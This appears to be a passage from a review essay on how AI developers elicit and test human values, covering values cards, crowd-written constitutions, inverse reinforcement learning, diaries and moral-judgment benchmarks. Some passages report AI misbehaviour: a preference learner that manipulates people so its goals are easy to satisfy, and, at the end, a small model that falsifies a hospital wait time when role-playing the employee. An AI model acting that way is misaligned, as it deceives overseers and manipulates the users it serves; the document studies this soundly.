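| Fine-grained | It is clear which value applies where and what it asks for | Cards gave more specific guidance than general principles in a sample conversation |
| Generalizable | Values carry over to new situations | People picked cards from other scenarios as often as cards from their own |
| Scalable | More participants lead to wiser values | One "expert" card rose in the ranking as more people's votes came in |
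| Robust | Outsiders can't easily manipulate the result | People who began with slogans felt as well represented as others |
| Legitimate | The people affected recognise and endorse the values | 89 percent thought their card had ended up in a fair place |
| Auditable | People can inspect the target and see where it came from | Anyone can trace a winning card back to participants' answers |

The evidence that values generalize could also count against the method. When participants chose which cards it would be wise to apply, they picked 38.2 percent of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3 percent of those from other scenarios. If the cards gave specific guidance, people would probably have preferred, at least slightly, the ones written for their own scenario. They may have chosen both kinds equally often because the cards were general enough to suit almost any scenario. The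 sample conversation doesn't rule this out, because one of the researchers played the user.

The "expert" card was "Informed Autonomy", the card produced most often by the 60 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. It came up in 22 percent of their interviews. As the researchers added more participants' votes, the card rose to first place under PageRank but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This suggests that the graph can reflect relevant experience without anyone choosing the experts in advance, though the evidence is one card on one question.

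Participants saw their card beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent thought its place was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues also say this shows that people endorsed the wiser value ahead of their own. But someone can think her card was placed fairly and still believe her own value is the wiser one.

Participants also rated the process higher than a voting exercise that the researchers ran with similar samples for comparison. Some of that preference may come from spending 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer. As of 2024, the researchers had not trained a model on a moral graph, so they didn't know whether people would like how such a model behaved.

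### Principles written by a crowd

The voting exercise was based on a project by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic trains its models partly on written principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked the American public to supply the principles.

The participants were 1,002 adults recruited to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and, after 30 votes, could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they thought irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

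To choose among these, the researchers used a program that sorts people into groups by how they vote. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the levels of agreement in the two groups:

consensus = share of group A agreeing × share of group B agreeing

The cut-off was 0.723. A statement supported by 86 percent of each group scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and is included. If 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller group support a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57 and is excluded, even though about 83 percent of all participants agree with it.

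The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process still involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The formula protects the smaller group only because its members vote alike and the program can find them. If 5 percent of each group have a disability and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily.

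The method also tends to leave out the questions that divide people. Participants proposed putting the common good above individual rights, and putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Both statements were excluded because neither won enough support from both groups. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that vague statements are kept instead, such as an instruction to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to settle conflicts between principles, and that these trade-offs need much more human input.

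Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

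Participants in this project voted on each other's statements but didn't have to defend their votes or answer objections. Citizens' assemblies add that step by bringing a selected group together to hear arguments and work towards a common position. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining such assemblies with interviews like theirs, so that a group could discuss its members' reasons as well as count their choices. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly on how fast to develop AI, rather than which values to give it.

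### What companies do with public input

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to at least five prompts and explained their rankings. A model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's document of rules for its models, agreed with the participants about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

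When a researcher proposed a change to the rules, a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported it, opposed it or didn't address it. OpenAI adopted some changes and deferred or rejected others. It didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them.

Anthropic took a different approach with its current principles, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors. In announcing the document, Anthropic described feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, but didn't mention a public vote. It has also begun conversations with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, which it hopes might inform later versions of the document.

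In 2026, public input can lead to changes in these documents, but the companies write them and decide what to accept. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. The new one explains the reasons behind them, which are the company's rather than the public's. Anthropic included these reasons because it believes a model needs to understand them in order to handle new situations.

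### Reasons made up afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually make moral judgments by quick intuition and look for reasons afterward. If that is right, an interviewer may collect sensible explanations that played no part in the judgments. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants' stated reasons match considerations they didn't express.

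Their interviews contain evidence on both sides. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether dependents should count. If people only used reasons to defend a gut feeling, these two would more likely have found a reason to keep their view. But another participant had said that working hours shouldn't matter, and after struggling with a difficult pair, began treating working hours as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This person may have noticed something important, or may just have needed a way to decide.

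Klingefjord and colleagues argue that values, as they define them, are somewhat harder to fabricate than slogans, because only someone who regularly lives by a value knows what to pay attention to. A nurse who has sat with dying patients will mention things that would not occur to someone repeating a phrase about dignity. This is a good argument when the person supplies the details, but in their study GPT-4 wrote the cards describing people's values, and it can produce convincing details about a value that nobody in the conversation has lived by.

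A better test is whether the reasons people give predict their other choices. If someone says she chose a patient because of waiting time, researchers can show her a new pair in which waiting time favours one patient and everything else she mentioned favours the other. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes a design of this kind, in which participants played a role-playing game and a language model inferred their attitudes to privacy from it. A few days later, participants answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a code on a flyer to get half off at a café, and the researchers compared their answers with the model's predictions. The researchers also tested an ordinary version of the model, which shows whether the inferred attitudes improve the predictions.

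How much an invented reason matters depends on what the builder wants to record. A reason that played no part in a person's choice is a poor guide to how she will choose next time. But it may still show what she endorses on reflection, because she may adopt a reason she first thought of during the interview and sincerely hold it from then on. The builder should ask her later whether she still holds it.

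### When the interviewer leads

Klingefjord and colleagues published one of their interviews in full. The participant first wrote that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred to God, the baby has a soul and feels pain, and abortion would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She was already a Christian then, but she would have had an abortion because she was, in her words, "more concerned about myself". She had since changed her mind.

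A verdict would have shown only her current view, and her plans at college would have suggested the opposite. In the interview, she described both and explained the change.

The card GPT-4 wrote leaves most of this out. It is called "Religious Adherence", and according to it, ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. It doesn't mention the baby, and it lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which she never brought up. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith. The chatbot told her that the card wouldn't guide its conversations with everyone, which was misleading because the purpose of the study was to combine people's cards into a shared guide for a model. It then asked her again. When she refused, it asked only about its conversations with her, and she agreed, "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked her for submitting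 her value, but the published card doesn't include her condition.

In the final graph, the winning card among those about religion was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT would consider the user's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a move away from ideology. They argue that many conflicts are illusory because people with opposed slogans often have compatible values, and they say they leave a gap in the graph when a conflict is real. But this participant's belief that abortion kills someone may have been exactly what she cared about, rather than a slogan covering some deeper value. If so, the method left out the disagreement without resolving it.

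The stories raise a similar worry, since GPT-4 wrote them to make each change of values look like progress. It could as easily have written about someone who drifted from hobby to hobby and finally learned the worth of discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people and say this needs more research. They could test it by showing half the participants stories in which the change of values is reversed. If majorities approved of both directions, the arrows would reflect the storytelling more than participants' views about which values are wiser.

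Their main answer to the charge of leading participants is that 95 percent felt their final card represented them well. But some 485 people shared 85 cards, so about 400 must have accepted a card that began in someone else's interview. Perhaps many people do share the same values, but they may also accept any card that sounds decent and is roughly on the subject. Researchers could check by mixing each person's card with several strangers' cards and asking the person to pick out their own.

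*AI and My Values* (2026) tries to avoid leading questions by having a model infer people's values from casual conversations. Participants then spend 90 minutes going through charts of the inferred values with a researcher. They are under less pressure in the original conversations, but they still have to judge a polished account of themselves that they didn't prepare.

### Who finds it easy to answer

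Explaining a value takes skill with words that clicking on a patient doesn't. Two projects that asked for explanations set restrictions that made their data easier to use but left some people out. Huang and colleagues only included people who had read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because without this requirement, participants in their pilot studies had been confused and gone off topic. Moderators also removed statements that were too badly phrased to understand. OpenAI let participants explain their rankings in their own language but required them to be able to read English.

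The researchers have partial answers. Huang and colleagues' moderators rewrote clumsy statements where they could instead of deleting them. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users. A chatbot that asks follow-up questions can help people who would leave a blank box empty, and 97 percent of participants reached a card, which suggests that it does. But Klingefjord and colleagues didn't match their sample to the population by education. A fluent participant may also get a more appealing card, which could win more comparisons. Researchers could test this by checking whether winning cards come disproportionately from people who wrote long answers.

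### Whether stated values guide action

Asking people about past choices is better than asking them to rank words like "honesty" and "freedom", because it ties a value to something they did. But they still choose which story to tell, and nobody checks it. Keswani and colleagues warn that their participants might reason differently in a real hospital. Klingefjord and colleagues interviewed each person once and didn't follow what they did afterwards, so their study can't show whether people would produce the same card a month later or live by it in the meantime.

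Values cards could make such a study easier, because they list things an observer can look for. If a father's card says he watches for moments when his son's eyes light up, a researcher could ask the son what he has been excited about lately and see whether the father knows.

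## Learning from behaviour and records of daily life

Someone who doubts the father's values card could instead watch him with his son for a month. Several AI researchers have built methods that similarly infer what people value from what they do. These methods don't depend on how well the father describes himself, and they can use evidence about matters nobody thought to ask him about. But they need a theory of how people get from what they want to what they do, and observing behaviour can't supply all of that theory.

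### From acts to goals

The main technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the inverse version, researchers record a person's choices, assume a rule for how the person chooses, and search for the reward function that makes those choices most probable under the rule.

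Suppose a man visits a friend in a care home on 30 of 40 Saturdays. A common assumption, also behind the formula for kidney choices, is that the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equals the difference between their scores. Here an option's score is its total reward, counting later consequences. The odds of a visit are 3 to 1, so the reward for visiting is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than for not visiting. If his other trips show that the bus journey has a reward of −1 on the same scale, the reward of seeing his friend is about 2.1.

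*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists separately developed much the same method. Copying is enough for a system that only has to repeat people's actions, but estimating their goals helps when circumstances change. For example, economists used Danish car owners' choices under very high taxes to predict what they would do under tax rates the country had never tried. In the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning in a real setting, Google Maps learned route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its suggested routes by 16 to 24 percent.

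Even if the man always chooses sensibly, several goals may fit his record. He may want to see his friend, or he may just like riding the number 9 bus, which stops at the care home. Both goals would lead him to take the same Saturday trips until the bus changes its route. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify the person's rewards up to a constant, but the proof assumes that the rule for how the person chooses is known.

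### Goals and errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when nobody knows that rule. Suppose a woman hasn't visited a friend who has been in hospital for four weeks. She may not care, may be exhausted, or may be afraid of hospitals. The table shows the rewards under each explanation, on the same scale as before, where making the trip subtracts 2.

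| Explanation | Reward from seeing her friend | Cost of the obstacle | Chance of a visit each week | Chance after a restful holiday | Chance once the friend is home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Exhaustion | 5 | 5 | 12% | 95% | 12% |
| Fear of hospitals | 5 | 5 | 12% | 12% | 95% |

Four weeks without a visit are about 60 percent likely under all three explanations, so the record gives no reason to prefer one. A change of circumstances would help distinguish between them. If she visits as soon as her friend goes home, the hospital was probably the obstacle.

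An observer still couldn't tell why she stays out of hospitals, because two explanations predict the same visits. Fear may have stopped her from doing something she cares about, or staying out of hospitals may be one of her goals, which she would defend. A helpful system might offer to go in with her in the first case and should leave her alone in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's goals into actions, including all of that person's biases and mistakes. The simplest case involves a planner and its reverse.

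| Goal | Reward for visiting | Reward for staying home | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See her friend | 1 | 0 | Picks the worse option | Stays home |
| Avoid her friend | −1 | 0 | Picks the better option | Stays home |

For any planner p and reward function R, they define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. It follows that

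(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The reversed planner with the reversed goal therefore takes the same action as the original pair in every situation, so we can't tell the two pairs apart by watching the woman for longer or in more places.

Preferring simpler explanations gives little reason to reject even the absurd-sounding one that a person reliably does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a person's goal and the planner that turns it into actions. Reversing both adds very little to the program. Some of the simplest explanations are also useless, such as that a person's only goal is to do, at each moment, exactly what she does, which would mean that nobody ever makes a mistake. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. This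 part of their argument is less formal than their proof, and it depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation was very short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers have to add what the two call normative assumptions, about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. People must make such assumptions too. Friends of the woman might readily agree that she is frightened and not callous, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer from such agreement that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone.

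### Supplying the missing assumptions

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman had already written such assumptions into their models of false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation by dividing a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is how strongly the person discounts the future. If k is 1 and d is in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she prefers to wait for the $110.

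In one example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A model that allows for temptation can infer that she preferred the café when she set out. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop, and the model can infer that she foresaw the temptation.

Evans and colleagues then showed 50 people three outings in which someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once. Their model gave a 59 percent probability that this person preferred the café, and 54 percent of the participants also judged that they did. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. With only 50 participants, 54 percent is not clearly different from an even split, but it shows that many observers don't simply count choices. Because the diner was fictional, the comparison can test whether the model's assumptions match people's, but not whether those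 assumptions are true.

A system that makes the wrong assumption about why people act as they do can harm them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work, loses sleep and misses the deadline. A system that assumed the student was chasing short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

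Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead. They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that researchers know the person's goal on some of the tasks. In tests with simulated people, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network they used to learn them introduced errors that outweighed the benefit. The assumption about similar tasks may also fail, since someone who is always late for trains may not misjudge hospital visits in the same way.

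Mistakes can even make people's goals easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous route whichever of two prizes she prefers, while an over-optimistic one takes the risk and heads for the prize she wants. Uncertainty can also help, according to *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which analyses how people trade one kind of mistake against another. Suppose the woman isn't sure whether her friend wants company. If she would visit when the chance is 30 percent but not when it is 20 percent, she must regard neglecting her friend as between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as intruding. Her choice would reveal much less if she were certain either way. But the calculation requires knowing how likely she thinks it is that her friend wants company.

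*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested such assumptions on real people's behaviour in two simulated road tasks, in which 52 people crossed a street and 47 overtook cars. Standard methods assume that people plan indefinitely far ahead, but Kim and colleagues assumed that people look only a few steps ahead and that the number of steps depends on the situation. With this change, the share of actions the model predicted correctly in episodes it hadn't seen rose from 55 to 65 percent for crossing and from 63 to 72 percent for overtaking.

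A model that only imitated the participants, without inferring any goals, did better still, at 69 and 79 percent. The new assumption also had little effect on the inferred rewards, which differed from the standard method's only slightly more than two runs of the same method differed from each other. It therefore seems to have mostly improved the description of how people act. Even accurate predictions of actions can't confirm the inferred goals, because a model in which people had the opposite goals and acted against them would predict the same actions equally well.

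Most of these methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out. Some participants in the repeated kidney study would violate that assumption, because they came to rely on fewer features over time.

### Values and ordinary activities

Inverse reinforcement learning works best on tasks with a few clear options, and most of what people do in a week isn't like that. Psychologists studying daily life have instead asked people what they value and checked whether their answers are related to what they do.

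In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019), 703 people in Poland reported how often they had done each of 209 things in the past year, from ironing to gambling. Two weeks later, they completed a questionnaire on 19 values. Most correlations between the values and the activities were weak. The clearest were between tradition and religious activities (up to 0.37) and between independent thinking and buying books (0.32). The highest positive correlation for caring about people close to oneself was 0.12, with writing poetry. It was probably this low because the list contained almost nothing that people do for friends and family.

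Skimina and colleagues found stronger correlations when they combined acts. For each value, they added together the ten acts that correlated most strongly with it. These totals had correlations with the values of 0.25 to 0.45. The average was 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the differences between people. Even that is probably too high, because the researchers picked the ten acts and tested the total on the same people. If none of the 209 acts were related to a value or to each other, the ten strongest correlations in a sample this size would still average about 0.09 by chance, and the total would have a correlation of about 0.28. Many of the real acts are correlated with each other, which would lower that second figure. The totals for tradition and independent thinking, both at 0.45, are well above it, but the weaker totals need testing on new people.

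In a second study, 374 people, mostly young adults, received seven prompts a day on their phones for a week. Each time, they wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes, marked whether they had chosen to do it, and rated how important each of nine values had been to them while doing it. This method comes closer to what an AI developer needs because it records the act and the reason together.

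The same activity often served different values. Of the 17 most common types of activity, 14 were linked to two or more values. Of the strong links between cooking and a value, 27 percent were to helping people one cares about and 18 percent to gaining an advantage for oneself. For work, 36 percent were to helping strangers, 21 percent to doing what others expected and 15 percent to doing better than other people. An observer who saw only that someone cooked dinner would have little idea which value it served.

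In the ratings, "Gain some advantage for yourself" was meant to measure the desire for wealth, but it accounted for 49 percent of the strong links for sleeping. Participants apparently took it to mean anything that did them good. A model trained on the researchers' label would wrongly learn that people sleep to become wealthy.

### What a diary adds

A diary can show whether people approved of what they had done, which none of these ratings does. Pavarini and Singh (2018), in *Pragmatic Neuroethics*, describe the design of a study in which 12- to 18-year-olds received a text message once a day for four days. The teenagers wrote about something good and something bad they had done in the past 24 hours, and about good and bad things they had seen others do. Pavarini and Singh expected the answers to depend partly on who was with the teenager at the time. The article reports no results, so it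 gives no effect size to compare with the Polish figures.

Such a diary is useful for training an AI because it pairs an act with the person's own view of it. The woman might write, "Drove to the hospital, sat in the car park, went home. Ashamed of myself." A location record would show a trip to the hospital, and an activity log would show some driving. The diary entry makes it very unlikely that she was indifferent, and suggests that she sees not going in as a failure.

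A developer should keep the parts of such an entry separate: the situation, the options she thought she had, what she did, and whether she stands by it. A model trained only on what she did would learn to go home, but one that also learned to predict which acts she stands by could begin to tell her goals from her lapses. Like the father's regret, her shame isn't proof, so the developer could also check whether she visits once her friend is home.

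### What the records miss

Diaries and phone prompts collect sensitive material. Participants in the Polish study reported drinking, sex and religious practice. They had agreed to take part, and the researchers kept their names apart from their answers. Agreeing to a study differs from agreeing to train a commercial model, so a builder should ask for that permission separately and let people delete entries. The diary also describes the sick friend's illness, but she hasn't agreed to anything. Removing her name may not protect her if people who know her use the model.

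Money and other people's power also affect what appears in the record. Participants in the phone study marked 4,254 of their 13,873 activities, or 31 percent, as imposed by someone else or by circumstances. Skimina and colleagues left these out, assuming that they didn't reflect people's true values. Leaving them out loses some evidence, because a mother who accepts compulsory overtime to pay for her children's shoes is acting on something she values. Some of the activities people marked as chosen were also constrained. Someone with two jobs may choose to sleep on Sunday rather than visit a friend. A system that doesn't account for this could rate people with cars and short working weeks as caring more about their friends. To avoid that mistake, a builder has to record what else people could have done and what they would have had to give up to do it.

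Some conduct leaves no trace. When the woman answers a prompt about what she has been doing, she may say she was watching television, and the visit she didn't make won't appear. The mother-in-law in Murdoch's example would have the same log before and after she changed her mind about her son's wife. The phone study also probably missed some times when people were busy looking after someone, because they had only 45 minutes to respond to each prompt.

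Systems that learn from behaviour can also change it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They show that a system trying to satisfy people's goals could gain by overriding those goals. If it assigns a small probability to people truly wanting whatever it pushed them towards, it may choose a goal that is very easy to satisfy and push them towards that. Builders should therefore be wary of treating behaviour the system influenced as evidence of what people wanted beforehand.

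### Combining the evidence

Since behaviour, verdicts and reflection have different weaknesses, it makes sense to use all three. Bayes' rule can combine them by multiplying, for each explanation, the probabilities of the pieces of evidence if that explanation were true. Suppose an AI developer starts by treating indifference, exhaustion and fear as equally likely reasons why the woman stayed away from her sick friend. She has also said in a survey that people ought to visit sick friends, and has written in her diary that she regrets staying away.

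| Explanation | No visits in four weeks | Survey verdict | Regret in the diary | Probability after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Exhaustion | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 48% |
| Fear of hospitals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 48% |

Her behaviour did not show whether she was indifferent, exhausted or afraid, but what she said nearly ruled out indifference. To find out whether she was exhausted or afraid, the builder could ask her or wait to see what she does after a holiday.

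The builder had to supply the probabilities in the middle columns, and these are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Multiplying them is also valid only if the sources' errors are independent. If the woman wanted to impress the researchers, she may have exaggerated in both the survey and the diary, and the method would treat the same exaggeration as two independent pieces of evidence.

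When sources conflict sharply, multiplying their probabilities can produce nonsense, because every explanation makes at least one piece of evidence very improbable. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may have said toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A system that learns from her words and one that learns from her behaviour may each be confident, but at least one of them is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues recommend becoming less certain instead of trusting one source over the other.

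They also describe an assistant that has to book Alice a flight. She has said she wants the shortest one, but has usually bought cheap ones. The assistant represents her stated preference as a weight of 1 on each dollar and 9 on each hour, and her past purchases as a weight of 9 on each dollar and 1 on each hour. Each flight's score is the weighted sum of its price and duration, so lower is better.

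| Flight | Score from what she said | Score from what she did | Score with the weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 50 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 35 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 40 |
| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 50 |

Averaging the weights selects the five-hour flight, which neither source put first. That flight might be a good compromise, but it could be useless if she needs to reach a funeral. Each of the four flights is best under some weights between the two extremes, so the assistant should ask her before booking.

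The system shouldn't ask the user about everything. When her words and past choices agree, Krasheninnikov and colleagues would usually have the system act on them, though both could share the same error. When the two disagree, the system should avoid steps it can't undo until it knows more. The researchers tested their methods only in a small simulated environment, but their advice suits an AI adviser whose user doesn't act in line with what she says.

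A system that relied only on the woman's behaviour might stop mentioning her sick friend, and one that relied only on her verdict might book a taxi to the hospital. Suggesting a phone call would be better than either. A call would let her keep in touch if she is tired or afraid, the suggestion would be only a small interruption if she doesn't care, and she could tell the system if she didn't want the reminder.

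## Testing a trained system on situations and tasks it has not seen

An assistant that rightly suggests calling a friend may have learned something general about friendship, or may only have seen a very similar case in training. The usual test, called a random split, can't distinguish between the two. Developers shuffle a dataset, train the model on about 80 percent of the items and score it on the rest. If the dataset has forty stories about forgotten birthdays, about eight end up in the test, and the model can get those right by relying on the others. The test also has the same gaps as the training data, so a model that has learned to count lives and ignore promises can still score well.

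Shortcuts that work on the training items also work on the test items. For *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), online workers wrote 12,000 short stories in which a character can get what they want either by following a norm or by breaking it, and each action has a consequence. A model given an action and its consequence, but not the norm, correctly classified the action as moral or immoral 98 or 99 percent of the time. The workers had tended to give good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones. A model that relied on this pattern might classify a successful fraud as moral.

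Emelin and colleagues built three harder test sets. The first held the stories with the most unusual norms, the second avoided the 100 words that appeared most often in either moral or immoral actions, and the third held stories whose two actions had nearly the same wording. Given only the action, the model was right 84, 79 and 80 percent of the time on the three sets. Given the norm, the situation and the character's aim as well, it was right 93, 92 and 90 percent of the time. Researchers still use the unusual-norms set. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) also withholds the norm from the model, because people rarely state norms in real life.

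### Splitting by situation, task and population

These test sets still came from the same workers, who followed the same instructions. A developer needs to change more than the wording to find out how well a model generalizes.

A developer can split the data by situation by setting aside every item of one kind, such as all the promises, and training on the rest. This is harder with language models, whose original training data may include published test cases. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) added 32 new handwritten cases to its ordinary test to address this, along with 220 legal ones. Using another published dataset may not help much. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models* (Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 moral datasets and traced most of them to three, all built mainly from Reddit posts and the work of online workers.

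A split by task tests whether what a model learned from one kind of question carries over to another. The developer might train it on verdicts, then check how it answers a value questionnaire, what advice it gives and what it does when it can act. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), six models scored 100 percent on Moral Stories, an average of 78.5 percent on ETHICS and 30.9 percent on Social Chemistry, where guessing would have given 20 percent. A perfect score on one task therefore did not predict a high score on another, though the tasks differed in difficulty as well as kind. Moral Stories gave the models the norm, while Social Chemistry required them to choose among five categories.

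To split by population, the developer sets aside everyone in some group for testing. Holding back a few answers from each person is a much easier test. *Who Gets the Kidney?* trained language models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on the same people's next 10 choices. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent, which was about the accuracy of a simple decision tree trained on the same choices. This is good evidence that the model could predict more of these people's choices, but it doesn't show how well the model would predict anyone else's.

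Suppose a developer trains a model on American workers' verdicts on everyday stories and runs four tests. The invented results include the score from always guessing the most common answer and an estimate of the best possible score, which is limited because people don't always give the same answer twice.

| Test | Model | Always guessing the most common answer | Best possible | Share of possible gain |
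|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 90% | 60% | 92% | 94% |
| New situation: promises | 74% | 55% | 90% | 54% |
| New task: what the same people did | 81% | 80% | 88% | 13% |
| New population: Indonesian adults | 70% | 58% | 90% | 38% |

The last column is

share of possible gain = (model − guessing) / (best possible − guessing)

The model's score of 81 percent is its second highest but its worst result, because most people acted the same way and the model did only slightly better than guessing that everyone would. An average of the four scores, about 79 percent, would hide this. Someone who only wants to predict how Americans will judge similar stories can rely on the first row, but someone who wants the model to act for them should look at the third.

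Each row also needs enough cases. If the developer tested only 100 promises, the 74 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points. A model that did well on new situations and new tasks separately could still fail when it had to keep a promise itself.

### Finding what matters in a messy case

Most test cases leave out everything irrelevant, so the model doesn't have to work out what matters. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this helps. They asked six language models and members of the public to list the morally relevant features of 12 published cases, and had 590 other people compare the answers in pairs. Four of the models did better than the public, and none did worse.

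The researchers then used 12 unpublished cases, removing morally loaded words and adding irrelevant details. This time three models did worse than the public. According to the fitted statistical model, judges would choose the answer from the weakest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, over the human answer about 41 percent of the time. The human baseline was demanding because the researchers had picked the best of several people's answers to each case. Professional philosophers did no better than the public.

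Those models are now old. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 1,000 cases, with and without distractions (irrelevant details, unrelated stories or old chat histories). The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same. This suggests distractions are less of a problem than the earlier study implied.

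The newer method compares a model only with itself, so it is inexpensive to use on thousands of cases. It also doesn't need online participants, some of whom now have AI write their answers. But a model that fails to account for a child's fear in both the tidy and the cluttered version of a case would pass. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on tidy cases.

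### From a questionnaire to advice

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that people and models claim with the advice they prefer. They collected 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice about work, money, study, relationships and ethics. In one, a parent is upset that an ex-partner plans to introduce their three-year-old to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. Two language models wrote possible responses, each meant to express one of Schwartz's ten values. The parent's options included insisting on being consulted in future and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed.

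Ten language models and 55 Americans filled in a value questionnaire and then chose among responses, though the analysis included only the 47 people who passed the attention checks. The correlation between stated values and choices was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. The human correlation seems to be calculated from the group's average scores on just ten values, so the difference is too small to show that people were more consistent. Group averages also can't show whether a particular person's choices matched her own questionnaire answers.

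The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, whether the models came from the United States or China. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

Some of that variation among people is probably noise. Each person answered about 107 questions, so each value came up about 43 times, compared with about 6,000 times for most of the models. Random error in a person's score for a value would be around twelve times as large as in those models' scores. But people also differed widely on the questionnaire, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the variation.

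The average person's choices correlated at 0.99 with the average model's. A model can therefore match people's average priorities almost exactly and still be a poor guide to most individuals. An adviser built on such a model might give the kidney volunteer and her brother the same advice even when they care about different things.

### From a verdict to an action

Huang and colleagues call these choices "enacted" values, but choosing the best response to someone else's post is closer to judging than to acting. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, put models in the position of the person who has to act. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office where the average emergency wait is 38 minutes. The hospital will get a bonus if the figure is below 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, the small open model OLMo-3-7B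 consistently chose to enter the true figure. When told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

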